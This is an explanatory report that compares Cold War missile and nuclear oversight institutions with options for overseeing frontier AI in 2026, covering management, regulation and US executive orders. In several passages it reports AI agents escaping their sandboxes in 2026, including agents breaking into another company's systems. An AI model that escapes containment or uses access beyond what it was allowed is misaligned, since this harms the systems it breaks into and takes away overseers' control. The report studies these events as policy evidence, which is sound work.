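# How governments build oversight institutions for technologies that existing management cannot handle

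## What oversight institutions do and which cases this report uses

In the mid-1950s the United States Air Force began to build intercontinental ballistic missiles, rockets meant to carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. It was used to developing aircraft by flying a few prototypes many times, correcting the faults that appeared, and only then paying for full production, a practice known as "fly before you buy". Johnson (2002) explains in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* that this practice no longer worked because each test flight destroyed the missile, there was no pilot to report problems, and the tests alone required a full production line to supply them.

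The Air Force changed its organisation as well as its engineering. It gave one office unusual authority over the missiles and hired a company to check the other companies' engineering. Later it set up a discipline for finding hazards while a missile was still being designed. Governments have done similar things for other technologies, especially nuclear ones. In this report, an oversight institution is a body that sits outside the team building a technology and can examine the team's work and advise on it, constrain it or stop it.

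Governments now face a related problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private laboratories build and own these models, and governments mostly do not buy them. The older institutions developed under different conditions, so it is not obvious which of their methods would still work.

### Oversight, management, control and regulation

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) finds that writers on management and on AI often confuse "oversight" with "control". It starts from a distinction that Cullen and Brennan proposed in 2017 in their work on company boards, where control is the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight is watching what other people do without doing it for them. Manheim and Homewood add that the two also differ in timing and level. Control acts before or during a system's operation, through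 the people and machines that run it, while oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to those who set policy.

Management means running the work: setting goals, dividing up the tasks, spending the money and answering for the result. Control means preventing failure as the work proceeds. Oversight means examining work that someone else runs, with at least the standing to advise and sometimes the power to constrain or stop it. Regulation means making binding rules for others.

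Suppose a company builds rocket engines. Deciding which engine to finish first and who will work on it is management. A pressure test that each engine must pass before it leaves the floor is a control. An officer from outside the company who reads the test records and asks why three engines skipped the test is exercising oversight. A government agency that requires every engine maker in the country to run such a test and keep the records is regulating, even if it never visits the plant.

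Oversight becomes harder to separate from control once the outside officer wants something done. Reading records does not prevent failures by itself. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. Their example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weak points. The testers may find a serious flaw, but somebody still has to repair the system or watch it more closely afterwards. An overseer who cannot use or trigger any control can only learn and report, and depends on others to act on the report.

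An overseer can also be outside one group but part of another. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector can be treated as a separate overseer of the line or as part of a larger system that includes it, and the choice affects how managers document and run the whole. The missile programme had the same ambiguity on a larger scale. The companies that built the missiles saw the Air Force officers who reviewed their designs as outsiders, while Congress saw those officers as the management. When missiles kept failing, a Senate subcommittee held hearings in the spring of 1961 and, as Johnson recounts, concluded that the programme's testing schedules had been too optimistic. The officers had set those schedules themselves, so they could hardly have judged them independently.

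The American government makes similar distinctions for its own agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, publishes *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*. Under these standards, management designs and operates an agency's controls, and an "oversight body" supervises that work. GAO allows the oversight body in some agencies to be one or a few senior managers, who would not count as an oversight institution under the stricter definition above. External auditors and inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies, are separate from management. GAO does not consider their work part of an agency's internal control, and management remains responsible for that control even when it adopts an auditor's recommendations.

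Somebody in that outside position is useful because internal controls offer little protection against managers who can override them. GAO warns that internal control can give only reasonable, not absolute, assurance, and it lists faulty or biased judgment by managers, collusion, and management override among the causes of failure.

The same standards also show that a legal requirement separates regulation from advice. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires federal executive agencies to follow them, but a private company may adopt them if it finds them useful and drop them later.

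Oversight does not work if the overseer does not understand the technology. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of oversight, and they give two reasons why a reviewer might miss one. The first is human error, which a further review can sometimes catch. The second is that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise a certain kind of failure, in which case adding more reviewers with the same gap will not help.

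### Four positions a government can hold

How much an oversight institution can do depends a good deal on the government's relationship to the technology. A government can own it, buy it, license it, or advise on it with the voluntary cooperation of its developers.

An owner has the widest powers. It decides whether the work takes place, appoints the people in charge, and can change a design or close a plant without asking anyone's permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of the United States' fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it. An owner can easily get access to the work, but it is examining its own project, so there is no outside view unless somebody deliberately creates one.

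A buyer pays private firms to build the product, and its powers come from the contract. It can write the specification, choose the firm, demand records, send inspectors, attend tests and refuse delivery. At Wright Field in Ohio, the centre of Air Force aircraft engineering, officers and civilian engineers reviewed and approved specifications, designs, hardware and tests at every phase of an aircraft's development. The purchasing policy that the Air Force adopted in the early 1950s required contractors to let it monitor their plans. Johnson quotes a 1953 description of the Air Force as having "the cautionary power of a partner and the final veto power of the customer".

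Such a veto can be weaker in practice than on paper. Johnson records that the Air Force handed substantial authority to industry because it had few officers with technical training when that policy began. Its leverage also depended on the form of the contract. If it hired a prime contractor, one firm that integrates the whole product and hires the rest, it had relatively little leverage over the other firms. It had more when it contracted with the firms separately, as associate contractors, and arranged for the integration itself. A buyer's powers are also limited to what it buys. A ministry that pays for access to an existing AI model is one of a great many customers, and the laboratory designed the model before the ministry placed its order.

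A licensor's powers rest on a law that forbids an activity without permission. It neither owns the technology nor pays for it. Nobody in the United States may operate a commercial nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse a licence, attach conditions, inspect, impose fines, and suspend or revoke a licence it has granted. The commission judges the plant that a company proposes and cannot commission one it would prefer, as a buyer could.

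An adviser examines what the developer agrees to show it, and can test, warn, recommend and sometimes publish. It has no contract for the product and no licence to withhold. An example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements were signed on 5 May 2026 and cover evaluation before a model's public release and after its deployment. Developers may also provide versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers see what a model can do without them. An adviser's access can therefore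 be extensive, but it depends on the developer's continued willingness to grant it.

A government can hold several of these positions at once, or move from one to another. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons complex and, after a 1954 law, also licensed private reactors.

### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from six American institutions and programmes. Other countries built missiles and reactors too, but the best-documented programmes were American.

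| Date | Institution or programme | What it did | Government's main position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Ran the nuclear weapons complex and later licensed civilian reactors | Owner, then also licensor |
| Late 1940s | Naval Reactors | Developed nuclear propulsion for submarines and ships | Owner and buyer |
| 1954 | Western Development Division | Developed the Air Force's intercontinental missiles | Buyer |
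| 1955 | Navy Special Projects Office | Developed Polaris, a missile launched from submarines | Buyer |
| Early 1960s | Air Force system safety | Looked for hazards in missile designs before accidents happened | Buyer |
| 1975 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Took over the licensing and inspection of civilian nuclear plants | Licensor |

The Air Force activated the Western Development Division on 1 July 1954, and General Bernard Schriever took command a month later, according to the official history in the U.S. Space Force's *Mission and Organization*. Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the missile effort the country's largest peacetime military development programme to date. The Navy's Special Projects Office had a comparable task, but its missiles also had to be fired from a submarine. Naval Reactors, which Hyman Rickover led for more than three decades,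 was an unusual joint office of the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so its staff could draw on the authority of both.

Unlike the other cases, system safety is a discipline, not an agency. It aims to find and remove hazards during design instead of after accidents. Its start is a little hard to date. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) records that the Ballistic Missile Division, as Schriever's organisation was called from 1957, gained a system safety office in July 1960. The handbook dates the first full safety specification to April 1960 in one passage and April 1962 in another, though the document's number, 62-41, suggests 1962. In autumn 1962, the director of the Minuteman missile programme made system safety a contract deliverable.

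The nuclear and missile cases offer somewhat different lessons. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) describes how industries developed formal approaches to safety in parallel after the Second World War. These approaches differed greatly, mostly because the industries had different problems to solve. Nuclear power and commercial aviation introduced new technology cautiously and changed their designs slowly, so experience could accumulate. Missile and space engineers kept adding unproven technology to very complex designs, with few chances to test it and learn. A method that relies on a long record of similar machines may therefore suit a reactor licensor but be of little use to a missile office. Frontier AI looks closer to the missile programmes in this respect, because each generation of models has new abilities that nobody could study in the last one.

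In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. The public bodies that examine frontier models include CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the European Commission's AI Office.

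Some critics doubt that nuclear history has much to offer AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history for AI and collects the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, its development is fast and uncertain, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts, show which arrangements failed, and get people to consider ambitious proposals.

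That answer is convincing for the purposes Hatz lists. It is less useful for judging whether a particular inspection routine or licensing procedure would work at an AI laboratory because, as Hatz acknowledges, transferring a policy directly requires a much closer similarity. Private development of frontier AI is not in itself the obstacle, since private companies also built the missiles. But the government ordered and paid for the missiles, and its order gave the Air Force the right to see the designs and reject the hardware.

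## Deciding whether existing practice is good enough

By the early 1950s the Air Force had decades of experience checking aircraft, and its contracts let it inspect and reject them. An officer who wanted a new missile office had to show why these checks would not be good enough for missiles.

One way to judge whether existing practice is good enough is to list the current checks, write down what each one assumes about the technology, and see whether that still holds for the new technology. A check can stay if its assumption holds. Otherwise, officials can keep running it, but a pass no longer means what it used to. Nobody in the Air Force framed the question quite this way, but Johnson gives enough detail about aircraft and missiles to do so.

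### How missiles broke the checks on aircraft

Before the Second World War, "fly before you buy" meant testing two prototypes in turn. The Air Corps, a forerunner of the Air Force, flew an "X-model" and asked for changes, then tested a "Y-model" that included them. Engineers at Wright Field usually added weapons and electronics later. Test pilots, crews and mechanics reported faults through the "unsatisfactory report system", and Wright Field engineers worked out the causes.

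| Check on aircraft | What it assumes | What happened with missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Flying prototypes before full production | A few machines can make many flights | Each flight destroyed the missile, so testing needed a production line |
| Fault reports from pilots, crews and mechanics | Someone is aboard and the machine comes back | Engineers had only the radio data they had arranged to collect before launch |
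| Test flights by the Air Force's own pilots | The customer can run the tests | Contractors ran the tests while officers watched |
| Adding weapons and electronics late | The parts affect one another only loosely | Engine vibration could break electronics anywhere in the missile |
| Learning reliability from experience | There will be enough flights to count | Each missile type made too few test flights |

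The reliability problem was partly arithmetic. The missile office's engineering advisers calculated that a missile had to succeed in 90 per cent of test flights, under ideal conditions, to have an even chance of working in a war. Each subsystem, such as the engines or the guidance, could then fail only 2 or 3 per cent of the time. For example, four subsystems that each work 97.5 per cent of the time will all work on about 90 per cent of flights (0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90). To show with 95 per cent confidence that one subsystem was that reliable, engineers would need about 119 flights in a row without a failure of that subsystem. The Atlas D, the first operational version of the Atlas missile, made only about forty test flights, and thirteen failed.

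The engineers therefore tested components on the ground as thoroughly as they could and used flights to study how the subsystems affected one another. The first flights carried only the airframe, the engines and the autopilot.

In April 1960 Brigadier General Charles Terhune, the missile office's former technical director, said that aircraft crews find faults because they want to stay alive, but that nobody had that motive with a missile. He saw a tendency to leave a missile alone "so it won't blow up". That same month one of Schriever's deputies estimated the missiles' reliability at 56 per cent, although the Air Force had told Congress it was near 80.

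Some of the old checks still worked. Reviewing designs and specifications before building anything made as much sense for missiles as for bombers, and Schriever's team wanted to keep doing it.

### How the Air Force reached its decision

Congress created the Research and Development Board in 1947 to coordinate military research. The board had two members from each service and a civilian chairman. Johnson considers it a reasonably good forum for officers and scientists to learn about one another's work. But it could not give orders, so it could not stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from developing overlapping missiles.

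Neufeld (1990), in an official history of the Air Force's missiles, describes similar trouble on another joint board. Harold Stuart, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, led an attempt to draw up a common missile programme. By January 1950 the services had agreed only that each would run a test range the others could use and that they should revive a joint group on requirements.

The Air Force's own review got further, partly because its organisers had arranged the outcome. In 1949 its director of research and development, Donald Putt, believed that the command responsible for buying and maintaining aircraft was neglecting research. Putt had a colleague write a speech asking the Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, to study the problem, and the vice chief of staff delivered it. Putt's group then chose the committee, which included Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, and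 James Doolittle, a famous bomber pilot and close friend of the chief of staff. Putt persuaded Doolittle to take the chief duck hunting after the committee had presented its results. Putt's group also chose the members of a parallel Air Force review, which made the same recommendations.

In the Ridenour Report, the committee called for a separate command and a senior staff post for research and development, and for better training and careers for technical officers. It also found that new weapons were far more complex than prewar ones, so it recommended that some engineers work on the whole system and that project officers have more authority. The Air Force approved the new command and the staff post in January 1950.

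Two reviews by hand-picked members are not much more convincing than one, but new evidence soon supported the technical part of their diagnosis. After the Korean War began in 1950, the Air Force found that many of its aircraft were unusable. A study group that included Schriever, then a colonel, investigated and produced a staff paper called "Combat Ready Aircraft" in April 1951. The group drew on the Ridenour Report, but the unusable aircraft were independent evidence.

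The group blamed requirements based on short-term needs, which led to constant modifications, and the lack of anyone in charge of the whole weapon. It also noted that in the Second World War, factories had delivered new aircraft to combat units and testers at the same time, so faults appeared after the aircraft were in service. It proposed dropping the X- and Y-models but keeping early production slow until testers had found the faults, and giving one organisation control of the whole weapon, including its budget. So the old sequence was in doubt for aircraft before long-range missiles became urgent.

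Even so, Air Force policy in 1952 was still to treat missiles as another type of aircraft. Colonel John Sutherland, who had argued for this, said that missiles had inspired awe at the end of the war but that the Air Force had since come to see them as simply aircraft. He thought "push button war" was still many years away. Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who led the new research and development command, asked how a weapon that could carry a hydrogen bomb more than 5,000 miles could be anything but revolutionary. The deputy chief of staff for operations told Partridge that some of his points were "very cogent" but did not change the policy. Neufeld suggests that the deputy chief was more worried about the Army and Navy taking over Air Force missions, which would mean that rivalry between the services decided a technical question.

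News about the hydrogen bomb changed the argument. In 1951 the Air Force had asked the aircraft company Convair to study a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land it within about 1,500 feet of the target. Early in 1953 Schriever learned that American hydrogen bomb tests had succeeded. Within days he visited the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton, who confirmed that warheads would soon be far more powerful and small enough to fit on a missile. More powerful warheads would not need to land as close to their targets. That August the Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen device.

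Trevor Gardner, a special assistant to the Secretary of the Air Force, helped set up the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, known as the Teapot Committee and chaired by von Neumann. It reported on 10 February 1954. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964), the committee expected the first missiles to be ready within five to six years if the program had proper management, money and priority, and if the performance requirements were made less demanding.

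The committee also wanted a new agency, with "an unusually competent group of scientists and engineers" directing its technical work. The Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority in May and opened the Western Development Division in July. The committee had some stake in its recommendation, since Ramo-Wooldridge, which handled its paperwork, later won the contract to supply the scientists and engineers.

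### Convair's objection

Convair had worked on the missile since 1946, using its own money after the Air Force cancelled the project in 1948, and it expected to be the prime contractor. Its managers and the aircraft industry's trade association argued that Atlas was ready for production engineering, the stage at which a firm works out how to manufacture a finished design. They accused Schriever's scientists of delaying it with endless studies. Frank Collbohm, the president of RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, agreed that the design was ready and that Convair could build it.

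Later design work counts against the first of these claims. Schriever's advisers found that a blunt nose cone would cut the weight of the warhead and its casing from about 7,000 pounds to 3,500. The missile could then shrink from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and use three engines instead of five. If production had gone ahead in 1954, the Air Force would have committed itself to a missile almost twice as heavy as it needed.

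The nose cone is weaker evidence on whether existing industry could have managed the job, because Convair kept the contract for building the Atlas airframe and assembling the missile. Schriever also had a stake in the answer. Johnson notes that he and his advisers recorded the contractors' errors because they needed to prove that the advisers were useful.

The B-52 bomber's development gives the Air Force's decision some support. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964), the usual project office, with Boeing as prime contractor, delivered the first B-52 with all its equipment in place and working. The same arrangement did not suit missiles because in 1954 no single firm understood all the technologies involved. The article, which is sympathetic to the Air Force, calls this a "management gap" and describes more than a decade of missile committees, directors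 and "czars". In 1964, people in the Air Force and industry disagreed about whether the gap still existed.

In *On the referendum #31* (2019), the British political strategist Dominic Cummings argues more generally that governments are slow to apply new technologies because their management and operational ideas are hard to change quickly, rather than because of the technology itself. His main example is Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse drone video. The project began with six people, none of them AI experts, and analysts were using its software on real missions just over six months later. The team prepared data, wrote software and collected users' comments at the same time, instead of passing the work from one office to the next.

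The missile programme supports Cummings only in part. Until 1953, heavy warheads as well as weak committees held back long-range missiles. Management became the main obstacle once the warhead problem looked solvable. Maven also shows a government learning to use a technology, which is a different job from judging whether somebody else's technology is safe.

### The same test for frontier AI

Four main kinds of check now apply to frontier AI in the United States. Companies write safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will look for and the precautions they will take. They also test models before release, sometimes with outside help. Courts can hold companies liable for harm. Sector regulators, such as those for cars or finance, oversee the use of AI in their fields.

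| Check on frontier AI | What it assumes | How well the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company has foreseen the danger and will follow its own rules when they are costly | It depends on the company, which can rewrite the rules |
| Testing before release | Tests predict behaviour, and risk begins at release | The first part is uncertain and the second is false |
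| Product liability law | The product is stable, and victims can trace the harm to a maker able to pay | It holds for many ordinary harms and is weakest for very large ones |
| Sector regulators | Each use is known and falls within some agency's field | It holds for many uses but not for the development of the model |

The assumption about release has failed most clearly. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer. A review that starts when a company is ready to sell a model may come too late for accidents like these. The British institute tests models for the government, so its failure shows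 that overseers can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent.

How well tests predict behaviour is harder to judge. People who put an agent in a sandbox expect it to stay there, so those whose agents got out had misjudged either the agent or the sandbox. But a few incidents do not give a failure rate. AI testers have an advantage over the missile engineers because testing does not destroy a model, so they can run it thousands of times. They still cannot reproduce every situation in which millions of users will later put it.

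An AI model is also less stable than a car or a drug. Its developer can update it after release, and a customer can connect it to email, a web browser or a company's accounts, which gives it abilities that the original tests may not have covered. Because customers can add to a model in this way, the developer cannot list all its uses in advance. But a bank that assesses loans with a model knows what it uses the model for, and so does the bank's regulator.

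Even an accurate test helps only if someone acts on the result. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. This is evidence that a company's own checks can work. Hatheway objects that the public then depends on the judgment of a few executives. He adds that the government review the White House was considering in May 2026 would not necessarily have blocked a release either.

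### The case for existing agencies and law

Many people who accept some of these problems still oppose a new AI regulator. The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, a 2023 opinion article, argues for turning "every agency" into "an AI agency". It says that AI causes harm where people encounter it, and that the agencies already overseeing those settings understand them. A new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railways, for example. The article suggests that existing agencies could hire AI experts and share a central advisory office with no power to regulate.

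Speakers at a panel covered in TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue* took a similar view. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, wanted regulators to address outcomes, such as discrimination in hiring or housing, rather than models or algorithms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that agencies were already pursuing AI cases. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University thought existing law had gaps, but wanted agencies to review their own capacity before anyone created a new regulator.

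This argument is strong where a harm resembles one that an agency already handles. An employer that discriminates with software is still discriminating, and the agency does not need to understand how the model works to prove it. Liability law similarly does not require anyone to predict how a model will go wrong, because a court examines the harm after it happens. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful.

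Neither argument works as well for an accident inside a laboratory. A railway regulator has no reason to be there, and a lawsuit comes after the harm is done. The threat of damages also deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds what it could ever pay for. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now while building up their ability to regulate. They accept that companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but think markets deal badly with risks to national security or democratic stability.

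Others would leave more to the companies. Bullock (2026) describes a libertarian position, "permissionless innovation", in which government only enforces existing laws and helps industry to regulate itself, for instance through voluntary standards. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the laboratories could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the United States would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favours a light law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

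Acting too soon is also a risk. Winter and Bullock warn that a government with incomplete information may lock in poorly designed rules, but if it waits, it may lose its chance to act, because institutions take a long time to build.

The Air Force's experience supports both halves of that warning. In October 1951 it placed every major weapon under a joint project office, with one officer from the development command and one from the production command. The two commands argued over where development ended and production began until they agreed on written procedures in March 1954. Within months, missile officers were bypassing the normal system. The preparation was still useful, because Schriever had spent those years on the new development staff, learning how to plan future weapons and get them through the bureaucracy.

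If an AI institution were built early, its first rules would probably also go out of date faster than its staff's knowledge. This favours the measures that Winter and Bullock recommend: reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government capacity to test models, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which seems optimistic if testing becomes mandatory and delays releases.

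Mandatory reporting would still need a law, because a laboratory that sells to the public has no general contract with the government requiring it to report. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one proposal, the Frontier Act, which two representatives from opposing parties introduced with four others in July 2026. It would require audits of AI developers and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. WYSO reported that, as of September, the leaders of both parties had shown little interest in it.

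## Giving one office the authority to act

When the Air Force opened the Western Development Division in July 1954, it had accepted that missiles needed their own organisation but had not settled how far that organisation could act alone. For its first sixteen months, the office had a high priority and a talented staff, but it needed the agreement of dozens of other offices before it could build anything large.

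### Setting up in Inglewood

The Air Force put the new office in a vacant church building in Inglewood, near Los Angeles airport, because Convair and most of the aircraft industry were in southern California. Bernard Schriever led the office. According to Johnson, the Air Force had planned to appoint Major General James McCormack, but his health ruled him out. Schriever could pick officers from throughout the Air Force and took many of the best from the research and development command.

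That command could not sign the contracts because the Air Materiel Command, which bought and maintained the Air Force's equipment, kept its authority over procurement. The Materiel Command therefore opened a field office beside Schriever's. Engineers from Ramo-Wooldridge directed the contractors' technical work. By early September 1954 all three groups were in place. In *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*, Schriever (1958) called their shared location the unique feature of the arrangement.

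The "one office" was three organisations that worked side by side, and Schriever did not command all of them. The procurement staff answered to a headquarters in Ohio that did not want them to become too independent. In 1955 the staff asked for wide authority to plan the missiles' supplies and maintenance. The Materiel Command's council refused, saying this would be like staffing "a little Air Force all by itself out there on the West Coast".

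Schriever's early funds came out of other Air Force budgets, so in October 1954 he made a fairly small request and expected to ask for much more in the spring. He and his deputy for programme management, Colonel William Sheppard, discussed hiding the total by spreading it across several budgets. Sheppard did not see how they could hide so large a sum in an appropriations act, so they decided to seek a single amount that they would justify and manage separately. By 1958 Schriever put the programme's spending at over a billion dollars a year.

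### Thirty-eight approvals

Schriever and Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who had helped set up the Teapot Committee, wanted President Eisenhower's support. In July 1955, with John von Neumann backing them, they gave him a simple briefing on what intercontinental missiles were and why they mattered. By September they had his endorsement, and the missiles were the country's top defence priority.

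This did not remove the paperwork. That September Schriever showed Gardner the approval process, in which a plan needed 38 approvals or concurrences from offices in the Air Force and the Defense Department. The money came from five appropriations. The process hampered test facilities most. Even if nobody obstructed a plan, 38 reviews of a week each, done one after another, would take 266 days.

Gardner had Schriever show the process to Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, who told the two men to recommend something better. They formed a study group under Hyde Gillette, a budget official in the office of the Secretary of Defense. Schriever later admitted that they had "loaded" it with people who would reach the right answers. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, appointed a second committee under his deputy, Reuben Robertson.

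The Materiel Command told Gillette's group that the existing system was sufficient, provided everyone felt the urgency of the programme. But Robertson's committee found that an average of 251 days passed between the arrival of the requirements for an industrial facility and the issue of a contract. Atlas had held the Air Force's highest development priority since May 1954, so a sense of urgency had evidently not been enough.

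On 8 November 1955 Wilson approved the new rules, which became known as the Gillette Procedures. They worked as follows:

- Schriever's office wrote one development plan a year, covering facilities, testing, staff, aircraft and finances.
- A new Ballistic Missile Committee in the office of the Secretary of Defense reviewed the plan. Johnson's chart also has a committee within the Air Force, so the route was short but did not consist of a single meeting.
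- The Secretary's office funded the missiles separately from the rest of the Air Force budget.

Other commands could no longer change the programme piece by piece, and had to argue any disagreement through the plan and the committee. Schriever kept sending them information because he needed their help, but he did not want "a lot of peons at the various staff levels" interfering. Johnson describes this as the Air Force's first full use of project management, in which one manager controls both the technical work and the budget.

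By 1958 the Materiel Command needed 43 days to issue a facility contract, a reduction of 83 per cent. Johnson credits the new procedures. They probably explain much of the improvement, since they removed the slow steps, but the president's endorsement, which came only weeks before the procedures, and the staff's several years of practice by 1958 may also have helped.

The rest of the Air Force had reasons to give way. One of Schriever's subordinates recalled that the operational commands did not take the missile very seriously and were content to let the "longhairs" develop it. Others on the Air Staff worried that Gardner might set up a separate project, like the Manhattan Project, with himself as its "czar". The Gillette Procedures at least kept the missiles inside the Air Force. A new AI office would be unlikely to benefit from the same indifference, since officials in Washington now take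 AI seriously.

In October 1955 the office also took on the first military satellite system, according to a history by the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center.

### How the office found its own problems

With fewer outsiders checking the programme, Schriever depended more on his own staff to tell him what was going wrong. From the autumn of 1954 the Air Force officers, Ramo-Wooldridge and the main contractors filled out a short standard status report each week and a longer one each month. One officer had sole control of these reports and used them to update the master schedules, which hung on the walls of a guarded control room.

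The room helped managers see quickly where the programme stood. It also impressed visitors, and Schriever used it for that purpose. Johnson thinks the reports were most useful to the people who wrote them, because they had to collect and check the data, identify problems and recommend solutions.

Once a month Schriever and his senior staff reviewed the entire programme at a meeting that became known as "Black Saturday". Project officers had to report their difficulties, and someone at the meeting took responsibility for each problem. This made it harder for an officer to keep quiet about a late engine or a failed test in the hope of fixing it before anyone noticed.

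The meetings could be effective because the people who heard about a problem could respond by moving staff, changing a schedule or instructing a contractor. An outside body that received the same reports would have had to persuade someone else to act.

But Congress could not rely on the office's frank internal meetings to keep it informed. The Air Force had given Congress a much higher reliability figure than Schriever's own deputy believed.

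### What the bypass cost

To save time, the procurement staff relied heavily on letter contracts, which allow a company to start work before the two sides agree on the full terms. Ramo-Wooldridge had the authority to send contractors binding technical instructions, but its engineers often preferred to persuade them in meetings or on visits, so many design changes had no paperwork. The procurement office had too few people to attend all these meetings, and at first it had no part in coordinating the formal instructions either.

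Suppose an engineer persuades a contractor to build a stronger fuel tank, but nobody amends the contract. Months later the contractor asks for more money, and the government's negotiator has no record that anyone approved the change.

Across the programme, procurement officers negotiating full contracts found that the official instructions did not match what the companies were designing and building. Costs rose far beyond any planned funding. A committee that investigated concluded in June 1956 that nearly everyone had been more interested in working fast "than in observing regulations". Agreeing on new procedures then took more than six months.

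Procurement staff at Air Force headquarters insisted that technical instructions come with cost estimates. Schriever's organisation resisted, complaining of the "law's delay", but gave in that November. By January 1957 officers were holding a contract meeting immediately after every technical direction meeting, so that the paperwork would keep up with the engineering.

The pressure to stop the undocumented changes came partly from the ordinary bureaucracy that Schriever had worked hard to avoid. The Gillette Procedures had freed him from most of it, but headquarters still had some say over contracts and money. Without that influence, the changes might have continued for longer.

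Air Force rules normally allowed only government officials to control the choice of contractors, but Schriever had Ramo-Wooldridge advise the boards that chose them. Johnson calls this a serious and possibly illegal departure from policy. Planners at the Materiel Command also complained that they could not get the information they needed to arrange supplies and personnel, because Schriever's office had not set up the groups that usually passed it on.

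Richard Hallion, the Air Force's official historian, writes in the foreword to Johnson's book that the bypass removed some necessary checks and balances, and he blames this for both flight-test failures and cost overruns. The undocumented changes showed up in the bills, which makes the link to the overruns clear. Gardner would not have been very troubled by the overruns. "We have to buy time with money," he said, and many in the government agreed because the Soviet Union was working on the same weapon.

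### Building quickly and holding back

Schriever got his authority mainly by removing other people's power to delay him. That made sense for an office whose job was to build missiles as fast as possible, but an office that restrains a technology needs the power to delay others. Giving an AI laboratory its own version of the Gillette Procedures would speed up the laboratory without improving oversight.

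Speed still matters to an overseer. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, an official who needed 38 signatures before ordering a shutdown would have been too slow to help. The short route from a problem to a decision is therefore worth copying, but the official also needs the legal power to enforce the decision.

A missile office also finds out about its mistakes more easily than an office that can block AI models. If Schriever's staff made a bad decision, a missile might blow up. An office that blocks a model may never learn whether the model would have caused harm. The company will know roughly how much money it lost, but few people outside it may notice that the office was too cautious. If the office is too lenient, the first clear evidence may be an accident. An AI office therefore needs outside review and a duty to explain its decisions more than a missile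 office does.

### The American arrangements of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which divides the work among many parts of the government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly design a scheme for examining new models. They must consult several others, including NIST. NIST has no leading role, even though its unit CAISI already had testing agreements with laboratories.

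Under the scheme, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed up to 90 days and that any actual regulation would have to come from Congress.

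The administration had planned to sign a nearly identical order in May but cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs, but both versions of the order ruled out oversight that strong.

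Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. CNN (2026) named its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering
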